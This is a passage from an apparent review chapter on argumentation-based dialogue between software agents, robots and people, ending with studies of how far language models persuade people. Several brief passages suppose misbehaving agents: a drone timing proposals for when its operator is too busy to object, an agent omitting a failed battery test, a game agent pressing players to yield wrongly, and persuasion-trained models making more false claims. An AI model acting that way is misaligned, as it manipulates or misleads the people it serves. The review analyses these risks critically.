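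Giving reasons helped most when the agents had to agree on the reasons as well as on the furniture. Walker gives the example of a union and a company that both want a shorter working week, the union because its members could earn more overtime and the company because its insurance premiums would fall. They can sign an agreement without sharing a reason, but if premiums stop depending on hours, the company may want to drop it while the union doesn't. Black and Atkinson's agents could agree on a restaurant for different reasons, so such agreements have the same weakness.

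A reminder could also show what the speaker had in mind. In one version of the task, the agents scored only when both noticed a pair of items of the same colour in different rooms. Mentioning the earlier item helped at every memory size. Agents with large memories could see several possible pairs, so they needed to know which one their partner meant.

A forgetful agent that can't think of an alternative may also accept a proposal without checking its value, because it assumes that anything is better than nothing. This does limited harm in Design-World because both agents are trying to maximize the same total score. But a drone built to get its inspections approved could get more of them approved by proposing them when its operator is too busy to think of anything else.

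Walker took her memory model from psychology, and at one setting it reproduces how well people remember whether a word was on a list. But there were no systematic tests of people on the furniture task. Her agents also forget but never get bored or annoyed, whereas a person told the value of every rug may stop listening.

### Do the agents need to argue at all?

Black and Bentley (2011), in *An empirical study of a deliberation dialogue system*, compared arguing with a much simpler procedure. For arguing, they used Black and Atkinson's system, in which two agents share a goal and judge each argument for an action by how highly they rank the value behind it. In the simpler procedure, the agents exchange no arguments. Each lists the actions it finds agreeable given what it already knows, and they choose one on both lists.

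Black and Bentley generated problems with 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 values and 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 actions. Each pair of an action and a value allows two arguments, one that the action promotes the value and one that it demotes it, so ten actions and ten values allow 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 arguments. For each problem, a program picked some of the possible arguments at random, gave half to each agent and gave each agent a random ranking of the values. The researchers varied the number of arguments from two to the maximum and ran 1,000 problems for each combination, about 1.8 million in all.

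They scored each outcome by asking what the agents would think of it if they knew all the arguments:

- 3 points if both would still find the action agreeable
- 2 points if only one would
- 1 point if neither would
- 0 points if they reached no agreement

Comparing lists failed to produce an agreement more than half the time, while up to 90% of dialogues ended in agreement, depending on the settings. Whenever the lists had an action in common, the dialogue also succeeded. Comparing lists scored higher than dialogue in fewer than 3% of runs. Agreements reached through dialogue were also more likely to be acceptable to both agents given full information.

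If the lists had several actions in common, Black and Bentley gave the simpler procedure the score of the worst one, because it has no way to choose between them. This scoring rule favours dialogue, but it can't explain why dialogue produced agreement so much more often.

A more serious problem is that any agreement scores higher than none. A drone and its operator get 1 point for agreeing on an inspection that both would reject if they knew everything. They get nothing if they fail to agree and she carries on with her map, though she may well prefer that outcome.

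When there were only two actions to choose from, the two methods tied more often than dialogue won. Many real decisions are between two actions, such as whether to inspect a building or finish a map. When the agents held more than about 80% of all possible arguments between them, any agreement they reached by either method was likely to be one that neither agent would have accepted with full information. The dialogue ends as soon as both agents agree to an action, so they may never mention the arguments that would have changed their minds.

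Black and Bentley doubt that their random problems resemble real ones. They ask, for example, whether arguments against an action are as common as arguments for it. The dialogues also grew longer as the number of arguments rose, and this growth was exponential when there were few values. A person, unlike a program, might agree just to end a long dialogue.

### Why agents that know the same things agree less

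In those problems, the two agents never started with an argument in common. In *Arguing from similar positions*, Murphy, Black and Luck (2016) reproduced the earlier results and then varied how many arguments the agents shared at the start, from none to all. They counted any dialogue that ended in agreement as a success, whatever the agents agreed on.

Agents with more similar knowledge agreed less often. With ten values and ten actions, the correlation between overlap in knowledge and the rate of agreement was −0.96, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. In some settings with ten values, agents with no arguments in common were nearly 50 percentage points more likely to agree than agents with identical arguments. With two values, the gap was within 15 points, and the trend disappeared when there were also only two actions.

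Murphy and colleagues explain that an argument can change an agent's mind only if the agent hasn't heard it before. If two agents know the same arguments and find no action that suits them both, nothing either of them says will help. If they know different arguments, each new one may change which actions they find agreeable, which gives them more chances to agree on one.

An example from the paper shows how this works. Two agents want to get to the park, and there are three arguments:

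- They should cycle, because it is good for their well-being.
- They should drive, because it is quick.
- They should not drive, because it harms the environment.

Suppose the first agent cares most about the environment, then speed, then well-being. The second cares most about speed, then well-being, then the environment. If both know all three arguments, the first will accept only cycling and the second only driving, so they can never agree.

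Suppose instead that the first agent knows only that driving is quick, and the second knows only the other two arguments. The first proposes driving. The second now knows all three arguments and agrees, because it cares most about speed. The first agent still knows no argument against driving, so the dialogue ends in success.

But the first agent has agreed to something that harms what it cares about most. The second knew about the environmental damage but had no reason to mention it, since its strategy is to agree whenever it can. This outcome scores 2 on Black and Bentley's scale. Murphy and colleagues count it as a full success, so their results don't show that agents are better off knowing different things. Some of the extra agreements may depend on one agent lacking information that the other has.

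Part of the correlation may also come from how the program creates overlap. It copies arguments from each agent to the other, so agents that share more arguments also know more. An agent that knows every possible argument finds no action agreeable, because for every argument in favour it knows one against that concerns the same value. Murphy and colleagues consider such cases unrealistic. However, the gap also appears between dialogues in which the two agents' arguments add up to the same total.

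The result may not apply to people who know the same things, such as old colleagues. Such people often care about the same things too, whereas each simulated agent had a random ranking of values that arguments couldn't change. Murphy and colleagues didn't test whether agents with similar rankings agree more often. They suggest that agents might also agree more often if they could argue about the rankings.

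All these agents used a single strategy. Murphy and colleagues cite a smaller experiment by Medellin-Gasque and colleagues. In its 20 starting situations, a better strategy made dialogues more efficient but didn't change the quality of the outcome. Parsons and colleagues had already proved that tactics sometimes matter, and 20 cases are too few to show that they rarely do.

### Learning from offers and refusals

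Negotiators may have different goals, unlike the two agents on their way to the park. In *An empirical study of interest-based negotiation*, Pasquier, Hollands and colleagues (2010) extended a simple form of bargaining, in which agents make concessions, by letting the agents also tell each other about their underlying interests and other ways to satisfy them. In their simulations, this worked better than bargaining alone.

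In *A belief revision approach for argumentation-based negotiation agents*, Pilotti, Casali and Chesñevar (2015) examined how much negotiation depends on the listener. Their agents resemble the two home-improvement agents described earlier. The researchers generated 100 situations in which neither agent could reach its goal alone and both had incomplete and partly incorrect beliefs about the other. Each agent also initially assumed that the other had the same goal.

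Even an offer without a reason contains information. An agent that asks for a nail presumably doesn't have one, and an agent that offers a screw must have one to give. If the first agent adds that it will use the nail with its hammer to hang a picture, the listener also learns about the hammer and the picture. The listener then corrects its beliefs to fit what it has learned, a step called belief revision. The researchers counted a negotiation as successful if it reached a deal, and they also measured how many messages it took.

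| What the listener learns from | Deals in 100 negotiations | Average number of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 35.5 |
| Offers only | 93 | 18.7 |
| Offers and the reasons given for them | 96 | 15.9 |

Learning from offers therefore produced 78 more deals, and learning from reasons added only 3 more. In these situations, reasons mainly made the negotiations shorter. Most of the benefit came from paying attention to what the other side asked for, which an agent can do without any theory of argument.

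*Assessing communication strategies in argumentation-based negotiation agents equipped with belief revision* (Casali, Pilotti and Chesñevar, 2016) examined what agents should say. Agents that gave no reasons made 93 deals, and agents that explained their requests made 96. These figures and the average lengths are identical to those in the earlier paper, so they probably come from the same runs and don't independently confirm its results.

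In the new part of the study, an agent that turned down an offer could explain that it didn't have the item requested, that it lacked something the other agent had assumed it could use, or that it didn't have the goal the other had assumed. With these explanations, the agents reached a deal in all 100 situations, and did so fastest when they gave every explanation that applied. This supports the point of Rahwan and colleagues' labour dispute example, that the other side learns very little from a bare refusal.

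The agents didn't need to understand each other fully. When they gave every explanation they could, about 60% of the initial gaps and errors in their beliefs remained at the end. Casali and colleagues left the quality of the deals for later work, so it isn't clear whether an agent with so many mistaken beliefs gave away more than it had to.

The goals also stayed fixed. An agent that wanted to hang a mirror still wanted to hang it at the end, and had only found another way to do it. We therefore learn more from the study about finding the means to a goal than about revising the goal.

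Both studies assume that the agents tell the truth and help whenever they can, so a listener can safely believe everything it hears. If an agent falsely said it had no nails, the other would stop believing it had any. Casali and colleagues name dishonest agents as a subject for future work. A person may also refuse a proposal without knowing exactly why, or for a reason she would rather not tell a machine.

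## Experiments in which people argued with robots and explaining agents

In *A study measuring the impact of shared decision making*, Azhar and Sklar (2016) had people decide with a robot where to look for hidden objects. They gave people three buttons, including one marked "Disagree" that let them refuse a proposal without explaining why. At the time, the researchers knew of only a handful of interactive argumentation systems tested with human users, and none involved a robot.

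### How the robot chooses a dialogue

Their system, ArgHRI, stores the robot's beliefs, its estimate of what the person believes, and a commitment store for each. The estimate is a very simple opponent model because it relies only on what the person has said during the dialogue and assumes that she tells the truth. The robot may assert only what it can support with an argument, as in the dialogue games of Parsons and colleagues. The program ArgTrust searches the robot's information for evidence for and against a claim, and returns "accept", "reject" or "undecided".

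The robot picks a type of dialogue by comparing its own view of a statement *b* with the view it thinks the person holds. Sklar and Azhar (2015) had already worked out this rule, which covers nine cases, in *Argumentation-Based Dialogue Games for Shared Control in Human-Robot Systems*.

| | The person seems to believe *b* | The person seems to believe that *b* is false | The person seems to have no view |
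|---|---|---|---|
| The robot believes *b* | No dialogue | Persuasion | Information-seeking |
| The robot believes that *b* is false | Persuasion | No dialogue | Information-seeking |
| The robot has no view | Information-seeking | Information-seeking | Inquiry |

We can apply this rule to the drone that knew its spare battery had failed a test. If the drone thinks its operator believes the spare works, the two disagree, and the drone can start a persuasion dialogue to correct her. If it thinks she has no view on the battery, the table calls for an information-seeking dialogue, which normally starts with a question from the party who lacks the answer. The rule doesn't require the drone to mention the failed test in either case.

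The rule covers beliefs but not goals. ArgHRI works around this by turning a disagreement about a plan into a disagreement about a belief *b*, such as the belief that the robot should search room 4 first. Rahwan and colleagues objected to treating goals as beliefs, partly because someone who rejects a goal usually has another one to offer. A persuasion dialogue about *b* can't end in agreement on a different goal, because the only possible outcomes are that both parties accept *b*, both accept its opposite, or they reach a stalemate.

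In *A Case for Argumentation to Enable Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sklar, Azhar and colleagues describe an earlier design that gave goals a larger role. The robot and a person make a fixed series of decisions together. They list possible goals and choose one, then list possible plans for reaching it and choose one. Before each action they check whether the goal and the plan still make sense, and if the goal doesn't, they choose another. The design also includes deliberation, in which either party can respond to a proposed action by proposing a different one, and negotiation, in which one can offer to do a task if the other does something in return.

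Azhar and Sklar tested a version of ArgHRI that had only information-seeking, inquiry and persuasion dialogues, so it lacked the moves that would have most helped a person and the robot arrive at a goal that neither had started with.

### A treasure hunt with two robots

In the experiment, a person and a robot formed a team to find "treasures" in an arena that only the robot could enter. The person followed the search on a map and looked at pictures the robot sent back. Moving, sensing and sending pictures all used the robot's energy, so it couldn't search everywhere. The team won points for identifying a treasure correctly and lost points for getting one wrong.

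Sixty people took part, nearly all of them undergraduates. Each played with two robots, "Fiona", which argued, and "Mary", which obeyed. Half started with Fiona and half with Mary. Twenty-seven participants played with physical robots in a laboratory, and the other 33 played with simulated ones.

Each game involved three decisions. The team made the first two only once, before the robot set off, and made the third whenever a picture might show a treasure.

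| Decision | With Fiona | With Mary |
|---|---|---|
| Which rooms to search | Person and robot each make a plan and settle any conflict by dialogue | The person decides |
| In which order | As above | The person decides |
| Whether a picture shows a treasure | Both must agree before the team makes a guess | The person decides |

The choice of rooms comes closest to a negotiation over goals. The game fixed the overall goal of scoring as many points as possible.

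Fiona's teams took longer to decide and then did better, as Azhar and Sklar had expected. They report the results as values of F, a statistic that compares the difference between the two robots with the ordinary variation among games. For the measures of performance, F would exceed 6.86 less than 1% of the time if the choice of robot made no difference.

Their paper shows the averages only as plots and gives no effect sizes, but we can estimate them roughly from F. The last column of the table gives F divided by the sum of F and the degrees of freedom for error (116 for most measures, and 356 for trust and ease). This is the share of the variation that the choice of robot accounts for, after setting aside the effects of using physical or simulated robots.

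| Measure | With Fiona | F | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent deciding | Longer | 55.33 | 32% |
| Time spent carrying out the plan | Shorter | 24.25 | 17% |
| Distance travelled | Shorter | 27.32 | 19% |
| Game score | Higher | 15.02 | 11% |
| Trust in the robot | Higher | 52.50 | 13% |
| Ease of collaboration | Higher | 18.47 | 5% |
| Understanding of the task | Higher | 21.36 | 16% |

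The F value for trust is almost as high as the one for deciding time, but the effect on trust explains a much smaller share of the variance because the analysis uses three times as many data points. Each person seems to have answered three questions about trust after each game, and the analysis treats all 360 answers as independent. Three answers from one person are likely to be similar, so this makes the evidence on trust look stronger than it is.

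The statistical analysis also wrongly treats a participant's two games as if different people had played them. The researchers misread their test for a normal distribution, taking small p-values as evidence for one when they are evidence against it. The differences in performance are large enough that a better analysis would probably still find them, but the percentages in the table are only approximate.

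Azhar and Sklar expected participants to report more effort and mental strain when they argued with Fiona, but found no significant difference in either. Most participants preferred Fiona for both simple and complex tasks.

The advantage of arguing over obeying also didn't differ significantly between physical and simulated robots on any measure. Physical robots finished faster because the simulator's timing was inaccurate, and they travelled further because a real robot has to keep correcting its position.

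### Advice or argument

The paper includes one exchange in full. A participant had planned to send Fiona to rooms 3, 4, 6 and 5, in that order, while Fiona's own plan was 4, 5, 6, 3. The system announced a conflict and let the participant agree, disagree, or ask why. The participant asked why. Fiona replied that its route had a lower cost, and the participant agreed.

People who played with Mary never received this kind of information. They planned their route on a map that gave no distances, and Mary visited the rooms in whatever order they chose. Mary used the same route-planning software as Fiona, but only to get from one room to the next. A more efficient route would reduce the distance and the time whether or not anybody argued about it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of arguing from the effect of good planning advice. A third robot that displayed the more efficient route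 and then followed the person's instructions would have allowed the two effects to be separated.

The higher scores may have come from shorter routes, which leave more energy for searching, or from the requirement that Fiona's teams agree on what a picture showed before guessing, which may have prevented some wrong guesses, or from both. The reported scores don't separate the two effects.

The study does not report how often people accepted Fiona's route over their own, so the source of the gains is unclear. If nearly everyone accepted it, the gains probably came from Fiona's planning. But if people often kept their own plans and still did better, perhaps having to compare two plans made them think harder. *Analysis of empirical results on argumentation-based dialogue to support shared decision making* (Azhar and Sklar, 2016) covers the dialogues separately.

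When a participant pressed "Disagree", Fiona carried out the participant's plan. Azhar and Sklar base this rule on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics and on people's legal responsibility for what their robots do. ArgHRI thus gives people the authority over goals that the model of Rahwan and colleagues had left unassigned, which protects them even from an agent that is too persuasive.

The robot also learns very little from the same button, because a participant who presses it doesn't say what is wrong. She may have a good reason to start in room 3, such as a hunch about where the treasures are, but Fiona can't use that reason to work out a third route that starts there and still saves energy. In the published exchange, the only possible results were the robot's plan and the participant's plan.

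Fiona's reply also gave the participant nothing to check, because it claimed that one route had a lower cost without giving the cost of either. The claim was presumably true, so agreeing was sensible, but we can't tell whether the participant was weighing a reason or deferring to a machine. An experiment in which the robot sometimes recommended the worse route would show the difference. The extra trust that people placed in Fiona would be welcome if they could spot the bad recommendations, but dangerous otherwise.

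### Understanding a decision without agreeing to it

Fiona gave up its plan as soon as the person disagreed. *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that instead keeps its decision however the conversation goes. It is meant to help people understand the decision, so the researchers replaced the usual locution "agree" with "understand".

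The dialogue begins when the person asks about a decision. The agent supports the decision with an argument, and the person can then query one of the premises or argue against it. Either party may use what the other has said. The person ends the dialogue by saying "understand", which the rules allow only when she has no queries or counterarguments left.

In the paper's example, the agent has made decision *c*.

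1. The person asks about *c*, and the agent supports it with *a* and *b*.
2. She argues against *c* from her belief *e*. The agent replies that *d* rules out *e*.
3. She asks about *d*, and the agent supports it with *f*.
4. She argues against *f*, combining her own belief *g* with *a*, which the agent had asserted in the first step.
5. The agent has no reply and says "understand". She does the same, and the dialogue ends.

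The person makes the last argument, but the decision stands. The dialogue still counts as a success, which the paper defines as the decision following once we add enough of the agent's arguments to the person's knowledge and remove whatever contradicts them. In this example, we would have to remove the rule behind her objection to *f*, which the agent couldn't answer.

The "knowledge" here is the person's understanding of how the agent reasons, which is separate from her own opinion. If the agent believes *f*, an accurate understanding of its reasoning should include *f*, even if she has shown that *f* is doubtful. Vasileiou and colleagues prove that every dialogue ends and that every finished dialogue is successful in this sense. By the end, the agent has said enough for her to reconstruct its reasons, provided she is willing to take them in, though the reasons themselves may be bad.

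The agent never presses a person to say that it is right, which benefits her, but she can't change its decision either. In the terms of Xydis and colleagues, the agent falls somewhere between a one-way and a two-way system, because it uses her statements to construct replies but never to reconsider its decision.

The researchers tested the system with people by inventing a household robot called Roomie that had lost its internet connection. Of the 100 people they recruited online, 97 completed the study. One group read a single explanation, which a program had tailored to assumptions about what they already knew. The other group could ask Roomie questions from a list of four that the researchers had written. Everyone then took a multiple-choice test about what was wrong with the robot and rated their satisfaction.

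| Group | People | Test score (out of 4) | Satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single explanation | 49 | 0.30 | 2.94 |
| Dialogue | 48 | 2.60 | 3.57 |
| Those in the dialogue group who asked one question | 11 | 1.18 | 3.09 |
| Those in the dialogue group who asked more | 37 | 3.02 | 3.74 |

The difference between 0.30 and 2.60 is large, but the lower score is suspicious because it is worse than chance. Each of the four questions had four possible answers, so people would score 1 on average by guessing. The single explanation probably left out most of what the test covered, or made some wrong answers look plausible. People in the dialogue group received more facts, so this study has the same weakness as the treasure hunt. It would have been fairer to give the other group all of Roomie's answers on one page.

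We also can't conclude that asking more questions raised scores within the dialogue group. Participants decided when to stop, and the more interested ones may have both asked more and read more carefully. The researchers wrote all the questions, so the study doesn't show how people would manage if they had to come up with their own objections.

### When an explanation gets in the way

The experiment in *Culture-Based Explainable Human-Agent Deconfliction* (Raymond, Gunes and Prorok, 2019) largely avoids this problem, because the players had all the information they needed with or without an explanation. In the experiment's computer game, a player crosses a grid on which eight software agents are also moving. The player starts with 50 units of fuel and loses one for every move or pause, one for every ten seconds, and five for every collision. Written rules determine who has right of way when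 two paths cross.

The easiest version has two rules. The agent with the higher rank goes first, but an agent on a task goes ahead of one that isn't, regardless of rank. The program represents each rule as an argument and settles each conflict with a short dialogue. Suppose a rank 4 agent with no task meets a rank 2 agent on a task. The first claims right of way because of its rank. The second replies that it is on a task, which defeats the argument from rank, so the first must give way.

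The player never saw these dialogues. In one round, the screen showed only each agent's path and properties, and the player had to apply the rules. In the other round, the screen also showed a hint containing the winning reason and one of the losing reasons. Each of the 35 participants played both rounds under one of three sets of rules, and half got the hints first. The map and the number of agents with priority over the player were the same throughout.

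| Version | Players | Effect of hints on the score | What players said afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: 2 rules | 11 | Lower (p = 0.03) | 6 found the hints not useful |
| Medium: 4 rules | 12 | In between | 4 found them not useful, and 5 used them to confirm their own reasoning |
| Hard: 9 rules | 12 | Higher (p = 0.019) | 9 found them very useful and mainly relied on them |

The players are timed, and reading a hint probably takes longer than working out the answer when there are only two rules, but it saves a lot of work when there are nine. The groups are small, so the harm in the easy version could be due to chance, but the pattern matches what the players said. It also resembles Walker's simulations, in which giving a reason helped or hurt depending on how much the listener could hold in mind and how much effort each message took.

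Players in the hard version had the most trouble applying the rules, so they were also the least able to notice a wrong hint, but most of them still relied on the hints. This did no harm in the game because the agents always applied the rules correctly. An agent that tried to get the player to give way when it had no right to ask would be most likely to succeed when the rules were complicated.

Raymond and colleagues based their program on argumentation, but the players couldn't argue and could only decide whether to give way. The rules settled every conflict in advance, which makes the game a good test of whether explanations save effort but leaves nothing for a person and an agent to negotiate.

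### Whether people see the same attacks

These programs all use some formal account of which arguments conflict. If a person sees the conflicts differently, she may not think the agent has answered her. *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (Polberg and Hunter, 2018) tested how well people's readings match the theory.

The researchers wrote two short dialogues about flu vaccines and showed them to people online, adding one or two statements at a time. At each of five steps, participants rated how much they agreed with every statement and explained why. They also said whether one statement was a reason for another, a reason against it, related to it in some way they couldn't specify, or unrelated. The researchers received 156 responses and kept the 80 from people who did well enough on tests of language, attention and comprehension, so these participants were fairly careful readers.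 The 80 responses, 40 for each dialogue, came from 69 people.

The first dialogue goes roughly as follows.

| Statement | Speaker | Content | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | Hospital staff don't need flu shots | – |
| 2 | Second | They are exposed to flu a lot, so shots would be good for them | 1 |
| 3 | First | The virus is only airborne, so a mask is enough | 2 |
| 4 | Second | It also spreads by touch, so a mask isn't enough | 3 |
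| 5 | First | The vaccine works by giving people flu, which makes healthy people sick | 2 |
| 6 | Second | It doesn't cause flu, only side effects that people mistake for it | 5 |

With F(S) again standing for everything acceptable with respect to S, Dung's rule gives:

F(∅) = {4, 6}
F({4, 6}) = {2, 4, 6}
F({2, 4, 6}) = {2, 4, 6}

Statement 2 survives, so a cautious reasoner concludes that the shots would be good for hospital staff.

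At any given step, no more than half of the participants recognised all the attacks that the researchers had intended, and by the last step only 12 of the 40 did. Seven people got them right at every step, and 15 never did. At every step, at least 36 of the 40 saw that the statements in question were related, but many disagreed about how.

These differences can change the conclusion. Only 21 people read statement 6 as a reason against statement 5. Nine read it as a reason *for* statement 5, eight couldn't say how the two were related, and two saw no relation. Suppose someone reads everything else as intended but misses this one attack. Then nothing defeats statement 5, and Dung's rule gives:

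F(∅) = {4, 5, 6}
F({4, 5, 6}) = {1, 4, 5, 6}
F({1, 4, 5, 6}) = {1, 4, 5, 6}

This reader applies the rule perfectly to the same six statements but reaches the opposite answer, that hospital staff don't need flu shots. If the second speaker were an agent, its program would record that it had won.

Some of the errors probably came from the questionnaire rather than from misunderstanding the statements. Statement 2 was a plain objection to statement 1, but at the first step, with only those two statements on the screen, 18 people called it a reason against statement 1 and another 18 called it a reason for it. Polberg and Hunter attribute this to initial confusion about the experiment, and most people later called statement 2 an attack. Participants were also judging somebody else's conversation, and people may follow objections to their own views more closely.

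Other differences had sensible explanations. In the second dialogue, one speaker says the children's vaccine contains only the virus, some stabilisers and perhaps a trace of antibiotics. The other replies that it contains a preservative called thimerosal. The researchers meant this as an objection, since a preservative is not a stabiliser. But some participants thought it was one, so they took thimerosal as an example of what the first speaker had described. An agent that checked its logic would find no mistake, because the two sides differ over the meaning of a word.

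The participants' explanations showed that they also relied on personal knowledge that they might not have mentioned in a real conversation. Learning a new fact didn't necessarily change their minds. An agent therefore can't assume that it has persuaded someone just because she has run out of replies. She may have an objection she hasn't voiced, or may not accept the agent's answer to her last one.

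Polberg and Hunter suggest several ways to make the theory more realistic. One is to let arguments support as well as attack each other. Another is to give each argument a degree of belief, since people used many more levels of agreement than "accept", "reject" and "undecided". A third, the constellation approach, is to assign a probability to each possible reading of the dialogue and apply Dung's rule to each reading.

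For the flu dialogue, we could estimate from the responses that a listener has a 21/40 chance of seeing that statement 6 attacks statement 5. If she reads everything else as intended, she will accept statement 2 with probability 0.525 and statement 1 with probability 0.475. An agent that had just made statement 6 could then calculate that its chance of having answered her was only slightly better than even.

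It would be more reliable to ask her. Fiona's three buttons could easily include a fourth that says "That doesn't answer my objection".

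## Experiments with machines designed to persuade people

In *Strategic argumentation dialogues for persuasion*, Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2023) had a program argue with British adults about university tuition fees of £9,000 a year. After each of its arguments, the program showed a menu of objections. Participants could pick some of them, concede the point, or say that they disagreed for a reason not listed. The program chose its replies using an opponent model, a technique that earlier researchers had mostly tested on software rather than people.

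### How the program chose its arguments

The researchers wrote 146 arguments and recorded which attacked which. They then recruited separate groups online to find out how people saw the arguments. Eighty people rated how far they agreed with each one. Because people can disagree about an argument, the model stores a curve showing how common each level of belief is, rather than an average.

Other participants supplied the concerns, meaning the things that matter to people about the topic, such as student debt or fairness. At least 40 people said which concerns each argument touched on. Another 110 ranked the concerns and took a ten-item personality test. The researchers used their answers to train decision trees that predict which of two concerns a new user will care about more. The program therefore inferred what its users cared about from their personality, age and similar details, without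 asking them.

To compare possible conversations, the program gives each one a score with two parts. One part estimates how strongly the user will believe the program's main claim at the end. In the paper's worked example, the claim starts with a belief of 0.8, and the user raises an objection that she believes at 0.6. This cuts her belief in the claim to 0.8 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.32. The program's answer then lowers the objection to about 0.43, and the claim recovers most of the lost ground:

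0.32 + (1 − 0.43) × (1 − 0.32) ≈ 0.71

Under Dung's rule, a successfully defended argument is as good as new. Here the objection leaves some damage behind even after a good answer.

The other part of the score measures whether the program talked about what matters to the user. If it argues about government finances when it could have argued about student debt, and a quarter of similar users care more about debt, that reply scores 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The program averages these scores over its replies and multiplies the average by the belief score, so a conversation with 0.75 for concerns and 0.8 for belief gets 0.6.

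There are far too many possible conversations to score them all. The program samples them with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that programs for the board game Go also use. Before each reply it repeats four steps 1,000 times:

1. From the current point in the conversation, it follows a line of replies and objections that it has already explored, favouring lines that have scored well or that it has rarely tried.
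2. At the end of that line, it adds the moves that could come next.
3. It plays out the rest of the conversation with a simulated user. Survey data determine how likely she is to believe each objection, and she voices a random number of those she believes, starting with the ones that matter most to her.
4. It scores the finished conversation and passes the score back to every move that led there.

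It then gives the reply with the best results. All this took half a second to five seconds on average, depending on how many objections the user had picked.

### What the opponent model added

The researchers compared this program with one that had the same arguments but picked its replies at random. Each participant set a slider between −3 and 3 to show her view on abolishing the fees. She then argued with one of the programs, which always took the other side, and set the slider again.

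| | Opponent model | Random replies |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 126 | 119 |
| Average change towards the program's side | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| Moved towards the program's side | 51.6% | 48.7% |
| Moved away from it | 41.3% | 37.0% |
| Conversations in which the program answered every objection | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Average change in those conversations | 0.165 | 0.203 |

Only the program with the opponent model produced a statistically significant change, and Hadoux and colleagues take this as evidence that tailoring works. But the two averages differ by 0.023 on a scale six points wide, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups' final views. Two results can be practically the same even if only one is statistically significant. The abstract of Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg's 2021 preprint described the tailored program as superior to the random one, but the published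 abstract omits that claim.

In 104 of the experiment's 126 conversations, the tailored program had an answer to every objection the participant raised, so its claim stood under Dung's rule. Only about 6% of those participants moved a full point or more towards its side. This result is consistent with Polberg and Hunter's warning, after their vaccine study, that people who run out of replies may not be persuaded.

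The case for modelling concerns rests partly on an earlier study by the same group, *Comfort or safety?*, in which a program argued that people should cycle to work. All 99 participants commuted by some means other than cycling or walking. The program either chose arguments that matched the concerns it predicted they would have, such as time or safety, or chose arguments at random.

| | Matched to concerns | Random |
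|---|---|---|
| Participants | 50 | 49 |
| Average change (scale from −5 to 5) | 0.33 | −0.06 |
| More in favour of cycling to work | 26% | 22% |
| Less in favour | 12% | 24% |

The researchers report a significant difference, with p below 0.035. However, their test treats the first group's results as exact expected values, which ignores chance variation in a sample of 50 people. If we work out the head counts from the percentages and run a standard comparison of the two groups, p is about 0.27. The study offers better evidence that people's concerns predict which arguments they like. When people picked the most persuasive counterargument from a list, they tended to pick one about a concern they had ranked highly. Concerns therefore seem to matter, but neither experiment establishes that a program can use them to persuade people more than random replies would.

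When the cycling program couldn't defend its first goal, it fell back on a second, that the government should invest in cycling. Its designers wrote both goals in advance, so users couldn't propose one of their own, such as swimming.

### Language models and the number of claims

Language models can persuade people without an argument graph or a survey of their beliefs. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults and 19 models. A model tried to persuade each person to adopt an assigned position on one of 707 political issues, and people rated their agreement with it before and after. The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the person.

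| Change | Gain in persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Instructions to provide facts and evidence, compared with a plain instruction to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (open models only) | 2.32 |
| Information about the person | 0.43 |

The second model was trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a listener's view, and at every turn it picked the best of at least 12 candidates. Hadoux and colleagues' program also predicted the listener's reaction before each move, but it used a theory of how arguments attack one another rather than data on what had worked. Picking replies with the second model raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model.

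Facts persuaded people more than psychological tactics did. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values were less persuasive than models simply told to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 claims for accuracy, and found that the training methods and instructions that made models more persuasive systematically made them less accurate. A designer who rewards an agent only for changing minds may therefore unintentionally cause it to make false claims.

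### Models against trained persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against people with a record of persuading others. In the first three of its four studies, participants discussed one of ten UK policies by text with a persuader, without being told whether it was a human or a model. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

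| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift compared with the control group (points) | Models' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best tenth from a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | Eight paid hours of research on issues they chose | 8.3 | 4.6 |
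| Debaters who returned for coaching | Eight more hours with a tool that showed what the model would have said | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The last lead comes from a separate comparison within the second study, so the two columns don't add up to quite the same total.)

The models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the models to roughly human length and speed, their estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of about 1.7 either way. The number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. This suggests that much of an agent's advantage over a person in text conversations comes from the volume of text it produces.

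Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes and contained 37 claims, or one every 23 seconds, so people can't have inspected many of them. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up, and false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones.

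In the fourth study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the models' effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the conversations about the charity, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

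### Eight weeks of covert argument

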